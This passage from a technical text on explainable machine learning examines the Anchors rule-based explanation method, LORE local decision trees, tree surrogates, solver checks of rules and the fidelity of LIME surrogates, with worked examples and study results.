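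A poor choice of parts has the same result. In the lending example, with 5,000 samples, the interval for the 45-year-old applicant's age bin runs from about −0.16 to −0.11. The interval excludes zero, so age appears to count firmly against the applicant, even though the model gives this applicant its highest output.

Widening the neighbourhood can even narrow an interval while making the explanation worse. Ahn and colleagues describe a straight line fitted to a sine wave. Over a short stretch, the line follows the wave closely. As the stretch grows to include several peaks and troughs, the fitted slope approaches zero, and their resampling intervals narrow around it.

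Slack and colleagues found that narrower intervals came with more accurate coefficients on a test function made of four flat planes. If all the samples fall on one plane, a linear surrogate fits perfectly and the interval is narrow. If they span an edge between planes, the error and the interval grow. For a fixed number of samples, an unusually wide interval is therefore a useful warning of a poor fit. A narrow interval is weaker evidence of a good fit, because it can also come from a large sample.

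Computing intervals at several kernel widths can reveal some of the variation that a single interval misses. For "bad", a narrow kernel gives a coefficient of +0.33 and equal weights give +0.05. With enough samples, the two intervals no longer overlap, so the difference cannot be sampling noise.

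## Anchors and the search for a sufficient rule

Even an exact coefficient does not show which other inputs it applies to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) illustrates this with a neural network that classifies the sentiment of reviews. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive coefficient. A reader who applies this coefficient to a sentence containing "not good" will wrongly expect "not" to favour a positive label there too.

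The paper proposes explaining a prediction with an if-then rule called an anchor. An anchor lists a few conditions that the instance meets, such as "the text contains 'not' and 'bad'". As long as these conditions hold, the prediction almost always stays the same, even if the rest of the input changes. If an input fails one of the conditions, the rule does not apply and the reader learns nothing about that input.

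Anchors explains only the predicted class, not the probability behind it. If altering a review lowers its probability of being positive from 0.8 to 0.51, the predicted class stays the same, but a further drop to 0.49 changes it.

### Precision and coverage

Let D be the distribution of perturbed samples, let A(z) be 1 if sample z meets every condition of rule A, and let f(z) here be the class the black box predicts. Two numbers then describe a rule:

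prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) | A(z) = 1 )

cov(A) = P( A(z) = 1 )

Precision is the share of samples meeting the conditions that keep the instance's prediction. Coverage is the share of all samples that meet the conditions. The user sets a threshold τ for precision. The program can only estimate precision from samples, so it accepts a rule if

P( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the acceptable probability of error. Among the rules that pass, the best is the one with the greatest coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues use τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05.

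In the "not bad film" example, suppose any output above 0.5 counts as positive. The model outputs 0.8 when "not" and "bad" are both present and at most 0.4 otherwise, so it labels a sample positive only if it contains both words. If the sampler keeps each word with probability one half, the possible rules have these values:

| Words that must be present | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 1 |
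| "film" | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "bad" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "film" and either "not" or "bad" | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| "not" and "bad" | 1 | 0.25 |
| All three | 1 | 0.125 |

Two rules reach the threshold of 0.95. The anchor is the rule that requires both "not" and "bad", because it has twice the coverage of the other. LIME's coefficients of +0.35 for "not" and +0.05 for "bad" suggest that "bad" hardly matters, whereas the anchor shows that the two words produce the positive label together. But like a surrogate that treats "not bad" as a single part, the anchor leaves out the effect of "bad" on its own.

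Short anchors can expose faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues asked a system that answers questions about photographs, "What animal is featured in this picture?" It answered "dog", and the anchor was the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" when they asked what floor was featured in the picture. For a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be rearrested, one anchor for "rearrested" included being male and black. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that using this model for bail decisions would be unfair.

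### How the search works

A text of 20 words has more than a million possible rules, far too many to test. The simplest version of the algorithm starts with an empty rule, which applies to every sample. It creates one candidate for each condition it could add, keeps the candidate with the highest precision, and repeats until a rule passes the threshold. For "not bad film", it would first pick "not" or "bad" and then add the other word.

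Estimating every candidate's precision accurately would take many queries to the black box, most of them wasted on poor candidates. Anchors therefore treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates and has to decide which lever to pull next. Each candidate rule corresponds to a machine, and pulling its lever means drawing a sample that meets the rule and querying the black box. The reward is 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 otherwise, so a rule's average reward is its precision.

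The program uses a bandit algorithm called KL-LUCB, which keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on the precision of each candidate. Each step has three parts:

1. It finds the candidate with the highest estimated precision so far, and the strongest rival, which is the other candidate with the highest upper bound.
2. It draws one new sample for each of the two and updates their bounds.
3. It stops when the rival's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε.

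In the first round for "not bad film", sampling soon shows that "film" has lower precision, and almost all further queries go to "not" and "bad". These two have exactly the same precision, so no number of samples could separate them. The tolerance ε lets the comparison end once any remaining difference must be small. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's precision is within ε of the best candidate's.

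The "KL" in the name stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Bounds based on it are tight when a rate is close to 0 or 1, which suits a search for rules that almost always hold. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an earlier version of the method, used Hoeffding bounds, which are equally wide for every observed rate. If a rule has kept the prediction unchanged in every sample, a single test at 95% confidence needs 59 samples to put the rule's precision above 0.95 with a KL bound, and 600 with a Hoeffding bound. The full algorithm needs more samples because it compares many rules and checks them repeatedly.

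Adding one condition at a time means the program can't undo a bad early choice, so the full version uses beam search, which keeps the best B candidates in each round (ten in the paper) and extends all of them. When a rule's lower bound rises above τ, the program records the rule as a valid anchor. It then discards every candidate with lower coverage than the best anchor found so far, since adding conditions can't increase coverage. When no candidates remain, it returns the valid anchor with the greatest coverage. The search is certain to end because a rule that lists every part of the instance is always valid. Each explanation in the 2018 paper took from a few seconds to a few minutes.

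### Can people predict the model better with rules?

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested Anchors with simulated users on three tabular datasets, which covered income, rearrest and loan default. They trained a logistic regression, a set of boosted trees and a neural network on each dataset. The simulated users applied explanations of some people's predictions to other people. One LIME user applied every explanation to everyone. A second LIME user made a prediction only when the surrogate's probability exceeded a threshold, which the researchers tuned on the test data until precision matched that of Anchors. The table gives the range over the three models.

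| Data | Precision, Anchors | Precision, LIME applied to everyone | Coverage, Anchors | Coverage, LIME with tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 95.6–96.2% | 79.6–81.0% | 7.6–10.7% | 17.3–21.6% |
| Rearrest | 93.4–95.8% | 65.7–76.6% | 1.1–6.8% | 1.5–17.3% |
| Loans | 96.7–99.7% | 77.0–80.2% | 16.6–28.6% | 5.4–12.2% |

On new people, anchors' average precision met the 95% target in seven of the nine cases. But one anchor usually explains little of the model's overall behavior. For the neural network that predicts rearrest, the average anchor applied to about one person in a hundred. Neither anchors nor LIME had consistently greater coverage, and LIME's threshold was tuned using the right answers, which real users would not know.

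The user study had 26 participants, all students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. For the income and rearrest data, they saw ten predictions without explanations, then one explanation, then a second. After each stage they predicted the model's output for ten new people. For two photographs, they predicted a model's answers to 20 questions before and after seeing explanations. Each student used LIME for one dataset and one photograph, and Anchors for the other dataset and photograph. The instructions were to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Precision here is the share of answers that were correct.

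| Task | Precision, LIME | Precision, Anchors | Answered, LIME | Answered, Anchors | Seconds, LIME | Seconds, Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one explanation | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% | 28.5 | 13.0 |
| Income, two explanations | 89.9% | 87.4% | 78.5% | 62.3% | 37.8 | 10.5 |
| Rearrest, one explanation | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| Rearrest, two explanations | 72.9% | 95.8% | 63.1% | 45.4% | 24.4 | 19.2 |
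| First photograph | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Second photograph | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% | 11.1 | 3.7 |

With Anchors, students were faster in every task and usually more precise, and 21 of the 26 preferred it. But they answered far fewer questions, so the share of all questions they answered correctly (precision multiplied by the share answered) was higher with LIME in all six rows. After one explanation of the income model, LIME users answered about 61% of the questions correctly and 28% incorrectly, while Anchors users answered about 43% correctly and none incorrectly. Anchors is therefore the better choice when a wrong belief about the model does more harm than no belief.

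Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, object that letting people skip questions favours very narrow rules. They tested 32 undergraduates, who had to answer every question. Half the model's predictions in the test were correct, so participants could not succeed by guessing the true label. Participants answered the same questions before and after seeing explanations. On income data, accuracy rose by 11.3 percentage points with LIME and 5.0 with Anchors. On film reviews, it rose by 1.0 and 1.7 points. Only LIME's gain on the income data was statistically significant.

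Each gain has a margin of error of about nine points, and the two methods' ranges overlap widely, so these results do not establish that LIME is better. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) also found LIME ahead of Anchors when machine-learning models replaced the participants. After training on 1,000 examples with explanations, these models predicted the black box's output with 100% accuracy using LIME and 93.7% using Anchors.

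One of the film reviews shows why a sufficient condition may not help. A model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was "bittersweet". Hase and Bansal then asked what would happen if several words were replaced, including "bittersweet" with "teary". The model's prediction changed to negative, but the anchor gave no reason to expect either answer because it doesn't apply to the new sentence. LIME did no better, since it gave only tiny coefficients to the changed words.

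### Which words Anchors selects

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, test Anchors for text on simple models, as earlier work did for LIME. They found that the public code differs from the 2018 paper in two ways. The paper's method replaces words with similar ones, while the code by default replaces each word outside the rule with a placeholder, independently and with probability one half. The code also looks for the shortest valid rule instead of the one with the greatest coverage, because computing coverage takes a lot of computation time. Their proofs cover an idealised version that tests every possible rule and selects the most precise of the shortest valid ones.

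This version never includes a word that the model ignores. If a model labels a review positive when it contains "good", or both "not" and "bad", the anchor for a review with all three words is "good" alone. That anchor is correct, but it doesn't show that "not" and "bad" together would also have been enough.

Repeating a word can remove it from the anchor. Suppose a model requires both "very" and "good", and "good" occurs once in the review. If "very" occurs m times, at least one copy remains after the random replacement with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵐ, which is also the precision of the rule "good". This precision is 0.938 with four copies, below the threshold, and 0.969 with five, above it. The fifth copy therefore removes "very" from the anchor, although the model still requires the word. Lopardo and colleagues observed this in 100 runs of the public code.

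For a linear classifier that reads TF-IDF values without rescaling them, they approximate the precision of a rule as

prec(A) ≈ Φ(M/S)

M = λ₀ + ½ Σ λ_j v_j (m_j + a_j)

S = ½ √( Σ λ_j² v_j² (m_j − a_j) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, λ₀ is the model's intercept, and a_j is the number of occurrences of word j that the rule fixes. The weight λ_j, rarity factor v_j and word count m_j are the same as in the TF-IDF analysis of LIME. M and S are the mean and standard deviation of the classifier's score over the samples. Fixing a word with a positive weight raises M and lowers S.

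The rule therefore adds words in decreasing order of λ_j v_j until its precision is high enough. A word's frequency in the document does not affect this order, whereas LIME's coefficient for a word grows with its frequency. In tests on three feedforward neural networks, Lopardo and colleagues replaced λ_j with the network's gradient for each word. The average Jaccard index between the top-ranked words and the actual anchors ranged from 0.45 to 0.76.

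### Long rules, rare classes and unstable results

Near a decision boundary, almost any change to the input can change the prediction, so a rule needs many conditions to prevent this. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whose probability of earning more than $50,000 was 57% according to the income model. His anchor had nine conditions, including his age range, race, marital status and occupation. It applies to very few other people, and we learn little from it except that his case is close to the boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more useful here. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) repeated the experiments on the three tables, and the longest anchors had between 12 and 17 conditions. *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes* (2023) also lists complex rules and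 very low coverage near the boundary as drawbacks.

Rare classes cause a similar problem. If a model rejects 97% of samples, a rule with no conditions already has 97% precision for a rejection. A rule for an approval needs conditions that raise the share of approvals from 3% to 95%.

Precision and coverage also depend on the sampling distribution, much as LIME's coefficients depend on the kernel width. If the sampler kept each word of "not bad film" with probability 0.96 instead of one half, "not" alone would have a precision of 0.96, because "bad" would almost always be present. The anchor would shrink to one word even though the model had not changed. For images, Anchors covers the superpixels outside the rule with parts of another picture. The network still recognised a beagle when the rest of the picture showed a human body or an underwater scene. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that these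 samples are quite unrealistic.

For tables, the program fixes the columns in the rule and copies the rest from a single real row. This preserves the correlations among the copied columns, but their values may still be impossible in combination with the fixed ones.

Repeated runs can return different anchors, especially when the model is confident. Suppose a model scores a review by adding 4 for "great", 3 for "good" and 1 for each of three minor words, then subtracting 1 for each of three other minor words. It labels the review positive if the score is positive. The rule "great" has a precision of 1 and "good" has a precision of 0.99, so both are valid one-word anchors. The idealised version would always return "great", but the public code may return either.

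Lopardo and colleagues ran Anchors ten times per review and compared each anchor with the words their theory predicts for a logistic regression. On a set of film reviews, the average Jaccard index was 0.32 overall but 0.59 for reviews to which the model gave a probability below 0.75. In another test of 100 runs, several anchors included the word "indie", which the model ignored. Lopardo and colleagues attribute this to the approximate search, since the idealised version of Anchors can't make that mistake.

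Two anchors with different predictions can also apply to the same input and so contradict each other. Ribeiro and colleagues considered this unlikely, but Siala and colleagues found such conflicts in all 12 combinations of dataset and model. The conflicts affected 0.25% to 9.38% of rule pairs with different predictions.

A theoretical objection is that an anchor may reveal little about a complex model. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible models to a less flexible set, meaning one that is less able to fit random labels. They prove that an anchor with a precision below 1 is not informative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, because such a tree can isolate any finite list of inputs in tiny regions and give them any labels while barely changing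 the anchor's precision. An anchor is informative if the tree's depth is limited or the anchor's precision is exactly 1.

This result assumes a worst case, in which the tree can be chosen after the test inputs are known. Someone who draws new inputs at random from the same sampling distribution can still expect a rule with a precision of 0.95 to hold for 95% of them. The proof matters more for an auditor who must rely on explanations from a company that could have designed its model to mislead.

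### Stricter rules and faster searches

Precision is an average, so a valid anchor can fail completely for a small group. If 5% of the people a rule covers are students and the model gives all of them a different prediction from everyone else, the rule can still have a precision of 0.95. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) proposes Sufficient Rules, which require the prediction to be stable at every observation the rule covers. These rules use the distribution of the real data, need no bins for numeric columns, and work for models that predict a number. Estimating stability at each observation is harder than estimating one average, especially where data are sparse.

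*MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) aims to reduce the computation the search requires by reusing work from earlier explanations. It stores a short, unfinished rule for each input it explains from scratch, such as "best" for "This is the best movie that I've ever seen". When a similar input arrives, it replaces each word in the stored rule with the closest word in the new text, so "best" might become "nice". It then adds conditions in the usual way until the precision reaches 0.95.

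For sentiment predictions by Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, this cut the average time per explanation from 513 to 59 seconds and the number of samples by 87%. For the five smaller models, explanations were 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast. The rules for Llama grew from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions on average, and their average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. Another drawback is that the anchor for an input can now depend on which inputs the program explained before it.

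Rules can also come from a decision tree fitted to the black box, as in LORE and ReasonX. *ReasonX* (2026) reports that its method was roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as Anchors on 100 test instances per setting. But Anchors produced shorter rules on average and always returned a rule, while ReasonX returned none when its tree's confidence for the instance was too low.

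## Local decision trees and formal checks of rules

An anchor gives conditions under which a prediction stays the same, but a rejected loan applicant usually wants to know what would change it. LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations) uses one small decision tree to provide both kinds of information. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) presents the method, which was designed for tabular data and for black boxes that choose between two classes.

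### How LORE finds its rules

LORE first creates 1,000 samples near the instance, aiming for half with the instance's predicted class and half with the other class. It does this with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters a set of candidates and keeps the best. The candidates start as copies of the instance. In each of ten rounds, the program swaps values between pairs of candidates, replaces some values with random ones from the data, and queries the black box. When it is looking for samples of the other class, it scores a candidate z by

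[f(z) ≠ f(x)] + (1 − distance between x and z) − [z = x]

Here f gives the predicted class, and a bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. The distance runs from 0 to 1. A candidate of the other class at a distance of 0.1 scores 1.9, one of the same class at that distance scores 0.9, and an unchanged copy scores 0. For the other half of the samples, the first bracket equals 1 when the candidate has the same class.

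LORE then fits an ordinary decision tree to the samples. Fitting the tree determines where to split each numeric column, so the columns need no bins. In the earlier lending example, where the model approves anyone under 50, the tree would split close to 50, and LORE would give a 45-year-old's age as a reason for approval. LIME, with its default bins, gave that age a coefficient of −0.13.

The rule is the path the instance follows from the top of the tree. In an example from Guidotti and colleagues, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 is refused a loan. The clerk's path gives the rule "if age is at most 25, job is clerk and income is at most 900, then deny". To find counterfactual rules, which describe what would have led to a different decision, LORE lists every path that ends in "grant" and counts the conditions the clerk fails on each.

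| Path to "grant" | Conditions the clerk fails |
|---|---|
| Age at most 25, clerk, income above 900 | Income |
| Age 18 to 25, other job | Job |
| Age above 25, other job, income at most 1,500 | Age, job |
| Age above 25, income above 1,500 | Age, income |

LORE returns the paths with the fewest failed conditions, which here are the first two. The clerk learns that an income above 900 or a different job would have been enough. LORE counts the failed conditions without measuring the size of each change, so a path that required an income above 9,000 would rank just as high. LORE can also turn a counterfactual rule into a concrete example by moving each failed value just past the cut, for instance by setting the income to 901.

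These rules describe the tree, and the black box may behave differently. Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on income, COMPAS and German credit data with three types of model. For samples covered by the main rule, the tree's predictions matched the black box's with an average F1 score of 0.96 (1 is perfect). For samples covered by the counterfactual rules, the score was 0.76. When LORE changed the instance as a counterfactual rule suggested, the black box switched class only 59% of the time. Four simpler ways of choosing samples did worse, at 35% to 50%. One likely reason is that the suggested values lie right next to the tree's threshold, so a small error in the threshold can put them on the wrong side of the black box's boundary. A clerk who raises their income to 901 as advised could easily be refused again.

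### Comparisons and a more stable version

In six of nine combinations of dataset and model, LORE's tree agreed with the black box on the class of the explained instance more often than LIME's surrogate did. For the three random forests, LORE's agreement rates were 90% to 94%, against 82% to 88% for LIME. For the neural network trained on income data, LIME had the higher rate, 99.8% against 91.8%. LORE also matched the black box better across the neighbourhood, but each surrogate was scored on the samples used to fit it, and LORE's samples were much closer together than LIME's.

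LORE's rules were about as precise as those from Anchors and applied to more of the test instances. They were also more stable. Over ten runs on the same instance, the features in LORE's rules overlapped more, with a higher average Jaccard index for every dataset and model. The smallest gap was 0.71 against 0.70, and the largest was 0.82 against 0.32.

LORE still depends on random samples, and small changes in them can produce a different tree. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2022), in *Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules*, therefore generate five neighbourhoods by default, fit a tree to each, and merge the five trees into one. The user can also list features that must not change. If the clerk cannot change jobs, only the income rule remains. A judge reviewing a risk score might instead want to see a counterfactual that changes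 the defendant's race. The defendant cannot act on it, but it could reveal bias. The 2022 version also runs each concrete example through the black box and discards those that fail to change the class.

The merged tree was more stable than the original LORE, with about the same fidelity. Its rules were shorter and covered more samples, but were somewhat less precise. On artificial black boxes whose relevant features were known, the new version identified those features better than LIME, SHAP and Anchors when there were at most 16 features in total. With more features, it did about as well as LIME and SHAP on rule-based black boxes and slightly worse on linear ones. Generating an explanation took more than five minutes on average.

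### Other surrogates built from trees

Trees can represent how the effect of one word depends on another. For "not bad film", a tree that splits on "not" and then on "bad" has four leaves, with outputs of 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4. It reproduces the model exactly, whereas the linear surrogate accounted for half of the variation. But a tree may need a separate leaf for every combination of parts. For ten parts, that means 1,024 leaves, each defined by a rule with ten conditions.

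Sokol and Flach argue in *LIMEtree* (2020) that LIME's separate explanations for each class can present competing or contradictory evidence. LIMEtree instead fits one regression tree to the probabilities of several classes at once. For a photograph that could show a wolf, a husky or a fox, each leaf holds a probability for all three, so a user can see which class becomes more likely when hiding a superpixel makes "wolf" less likely. Separate surrogates for "wolf" and "husky" might select different superpixels, which makes their explanations hard to compare.

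LIME-SUP uses a tree to divide the whole dataset into regions and fits a simple model in each. The older K-LIME forms its regions by clustering similar rows, which Botari and colleagues describe as a similar strategy without supervision. In the lending example, a cluster of similar applicants can include people on both sides of 50, whereas a tree guided by the black-box model's outputs can split there. According to *Locally Interpretable Models and Effects based on Supervised Partitioning (LIME-SUP)* (2018), the method stops splitting where a linear model already fits, and both of its versions performed better than K-LIME. The upper splits also give a rough picture of the whole black-box model. However, everyone in a region shares the same local model, so the explanation is less specific to the individual than LORE's.

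An ordinary decision tree makes sharp cuts, so it can send an income of 899 one way and 901 the other. A neural decision tree replaces each sharp cut with a smooth curve, tanh(γu), where u is the distance from the cut and γ sets the steepness. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (March 2026) introduced NDT-LIME, which fits an ordinary tree to LIME's weighted samples, converts it into a small neural network, and then adjusts the cuts and leaf values to reduce the error.

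The paper compares three surrogates for a neural network with four hidden layers. It measures stability as the average cosine similarity between explanations from repeated runs, where 1 means the features always have the same relative importance.

| Dataset | R², linear | R², ordinary tree | R², neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
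| Iris | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.994 | 0.943 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Forest cover | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.984 | 0.931 |
| California housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Ames housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree fitted best on seven of the eight datasets. The linear surrogate fitted best on Ames housing, and on diabetes it fitted far better than the ordinary tree, which can follow a straight slope only in steps. GLIME, which keeps a linear surrogate but changes the sampling, fitted better than the neural tree on breast cancer (0.83) and Ames housing (0.91). The paper computes R² on the perturbed samples and mentions no separate test samples. If the surrogates were fitted to these same samples, the more flexible ones had an advantage.

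The better-fitting explanations were also less stable on every dataset, most clearly on the digits. The paper suggests that this variation can raise the chance of finding the most faithful explanation, but this hardly helps a user who runs the method only once.

Gradual cuts also make the rules less exact. With γ = 1, the value used in the experiments, a feature 0.1 above the cut gives a signal of about 0.1, where an ordinary tree would give 1. Unless training makes the cut much steeper, several leaves contribute to the prediction. The paper maintains that a user can still follow a path through the neural tree and read off its conditions, but when several leaves contribute, a single path describes only part of the prediction.

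### How a solver checks a rule

All of these methods use samples to get information about the black box. If the model's inner workings are available, a solver can instead determine whether a rule has any exceptions. A solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic constraints, or proves that none exist.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, did this for boosted trees, a type of model that adds up the scores of many small trees. Each path through a tree becomes a constraint, such as "if the animal has a tail, this tree's score is −0.0547". Further constraints add up the scores for each class. The solver then looks for an input that meets three requirements:

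- It satisfies the rule.
- Its scores follow from the model's constraints.
- Some other class scores at least as high as the predicted one.

If no such input exists, the rule guarantees the prediction. If the solver finds one, that input is a counterexample.

Their example is a model with seven trees, one for each class of animal, that each test a single feature. The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explained this prediction with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". A toad also meets these conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The reptile tree tests only whether the animal is venomous, and the amphibian tree tests only whether it has a tail. The viper scores 0.0290 as a reptile and −0.0547 as an amphibian, while the toad scores −0.0445 and 0.0079. The anchor includes neither feature, and two of its four conditions, hair and teeth, concern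 features the model never uses.

To find a valid rule, the program starts with all of the viper's features and tries dropping them one at a time. Each time, the solver checks whether the remaining conditions still guarantee "reptile". If they don't, the program puts the feature back. The resulting rule was "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs, a tail". Dropping any of these conditions would allow an exception. However, replacing "a tail" with "venomous" gives another valid rule of the same length, because a venomous animal's reptile score exceeds its amphibian score with or without a tail. The order in which the program tries the features determines which rule the user sees.

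### How often the rules fail

Ignatiev and colleagues checked explanations for every distinct row in five datasets. The models had 50 trees per class, each with a depth of three. LIME does not produce rules, so the researchers treated the features it selected as conditions and set it to select as many features as a valid rule had. In the table, a minimal rule is a valid rule that would stop being valid if any condition were dropped, and the shortest rule has the fewest conditions of all valid rules.

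| Data | LIME, share with a counterexample | Anchors, share with a counterexample | Conditions, Anchors | Conditions, minimal rule | Conditions, shortest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Loans | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Rearrest | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| COMPAS | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 |

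Some of the rules without a counterexample were longer than necessary. This affected up to 20.6% of LIME's explanations (on COMPAS) but at most 1.7% of those from Anchors.

The failure rates are less serious than they look, because a single exception among all possible inputs counts as a failure. An anchor can therefore reach its target precision of 95% and still fail. The results for LIME are harder to interpret, since its coefficients don't guarantee that the selected features are enough to determine the prediction.

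A counterexample may also be a person who could not exist. The solver considers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones such as the customer over 65 without a pension in the rail pass example. Making a rule hold in such cases adds conditions that no real applicant needs. The toad doesn't have this problem because it is a row in the dataset. For other rules, a user can add constraints to exclude impossible combinations, but only the ones they think of. An auditor who suspects that a model was designed to mislead still has reason to want rules with no exceptions, because of the proof by Günther and colleagues.

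An exact check requires the model itself, so someone who can only send queries cannot run one. It can also be slow. Checking one explanation took less than 0.2 seconds on average for four of the datasets and 1.3 seconds for German credit, which has the most features. Producing a minimal rule from a failed anchor took about 8 seconds on German credit, and finding the shortest rule took 63 seconds. Finding even a minimal rule is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The times for 50 shallow trees per class are therefore a poor guide to how long a much larger model would take.

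## How well a linear surrogate can fit the model

Users who can only query a model check a surrogate mainly by how well it fits. Local fidelity is how closely the surrogate reproduces the black box's outputs in a stated neighbourhood of the instance. Ribeiro and colleagues call it essential, but accept that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. Any fidelity score depends on the test inputs, the error measure and the baseline used for comparison.

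### What a fidelity score measures

A common measure is the root mean square error (RMSE):

RMSE = √( average of [ f(h(z)) − g(z) ]² over samples z from D )

where D is the distribution of the test inputs. RMSE has the same units as the output, so for a probability, 0.05 means a typical miss of five percentage points. R² compares the squared error with the variation of the outputs in D, so it also depends on how much the black box varies there.

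The smallest possible D contains only the instance x. Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018), in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, object that a surrogate can then score perfectly with an intercept of f(x) and a coefficient of zero for every feature. Such a surrogate gives no reason for the prediction. They recommend drawing new points around each instance and averaging the surrogate's error over those points.

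LIME computes its R² on the same samples it used to fit the surrogate. Holding out some samples for testing is standard practice in machine learning, but Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, know of no LIME implementation that does so. Suppose an image has 60 superpixels and the model's outputs have no linear relation to any of them. An ordinary least-squares fit to 1,000 samples would still have an R² of about 0.06 on those samples, and a fit to only 100 would have an R² of about 0.6, because 60 coefficients can fit chance patterns. On new samples, the R² would be zero or lower.

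Even with plenty of samples, distant ones can hide a poor fit near the instance. Suppose a model's output equals the value of a single feature, which is spread evenly from −10 to 10, except within half a unit of the instance, where the output falls by one for each unit the feature rises. A line with a slope of 1 has an R² above 0.999 over the whole range. Within that half unit, its coefficient has the wrong sign and its R² is −3, because its squared errors are four times those of a surrogate that always predicts the local average.

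### Interactions, flat regions and thresholds

Suppose a safety camera's model outputs 1, for an alarm, when exactly one of a worker's two gloves is visible, and 0 otherwise. The instance is a photograph showing both gloves, each in its own superpixel, so the output is 0. If the sampler keeps each superpixel with probability q, the coefficient of a glove is the average output with it minus the average output without it:

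(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

When q = 0.5, as in LIME's image sampler, and the weights are equal, both coefficients are 0. The surrogate outputs 0.5 for every sample, and R² is 0. A reader would conclude that the gloves do not matter, even though the model uses only the gloves.

With q = 0.9, both coefficients are −0.8, which correctly shows that hiding either glove alone sets off the alarm. The alarm sounds in 18% of these samples, so the variance of the model's output is 0.18 × 0.82, or about 0.148. The surrogate's mean squared error is 0.032, which gives an R² of about 0.78. Most of the error comes from the 1% of samples in which both gloves are hidden, where the surrogate outputs 1.62 and the model outputs 0.

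The next table gives the RMSE of three surrogates on three sets of test inputs.

| Surrogate | The photograph alone | Samples with q = 0.9 | Samples with q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Fitted with q = 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Fitted with q = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each of the three surrogates fits best in one column, so their ranking depends on the choice of test inputs. It also matters how error is measured. If the only test is whether the surrogate and the model fall on the same side of 0.5, the surrogate fitted with q = 0.9 agrees with the model on 99% of the samples from its own neighbourhood.

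In a flat region, the same surrogate can look excellent by RMSE and terrible by R². Suppose a confident classifier's outputs near the instance all lie between 0.989 and 0.991 and vary with no linear trend. RMSE is then at most about 0.001, but R² is close to 0. If the outputs do not vary at all, R² is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

A smooth curve looks straighter in a narrower neighbourhood, but a step at a threshold does not. For example, the lender approves every applicant who earns more than 50,000. If the samples are spread evenly up to 10,000 on either side of that figure, the best line rises by 0.075 for each extra 1,000 of income. If they extend only 1,000 on either side, it rises by 0.75. R² is 0.75 in both cases, so the narrower neighbourhood makes the coefficient ten times as large without improving the fit.

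Income gets a coefficient of zero if all the samples fall on one side of the threshold, as with the applicant who earned 80,000. Plumb and colleagues warn that a zero can therefore mean either that a feature has no effect or that the prediction jumps at a value of the feature outside the neighbourhood. Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues also argue in *MASALA* that a single neighbourhood size is inadequate for explaining a model.

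### Why the 2016 recall test settles little

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on models simple enough that the features they used were known. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that no model used more than ten words for any review. LIME then listed ten words per review, using 15,000 samples. On average, its lists included more than 90% of the words the model had used, for both types of model and both datasets. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, because removing a single word often left a tree's output unchanged.

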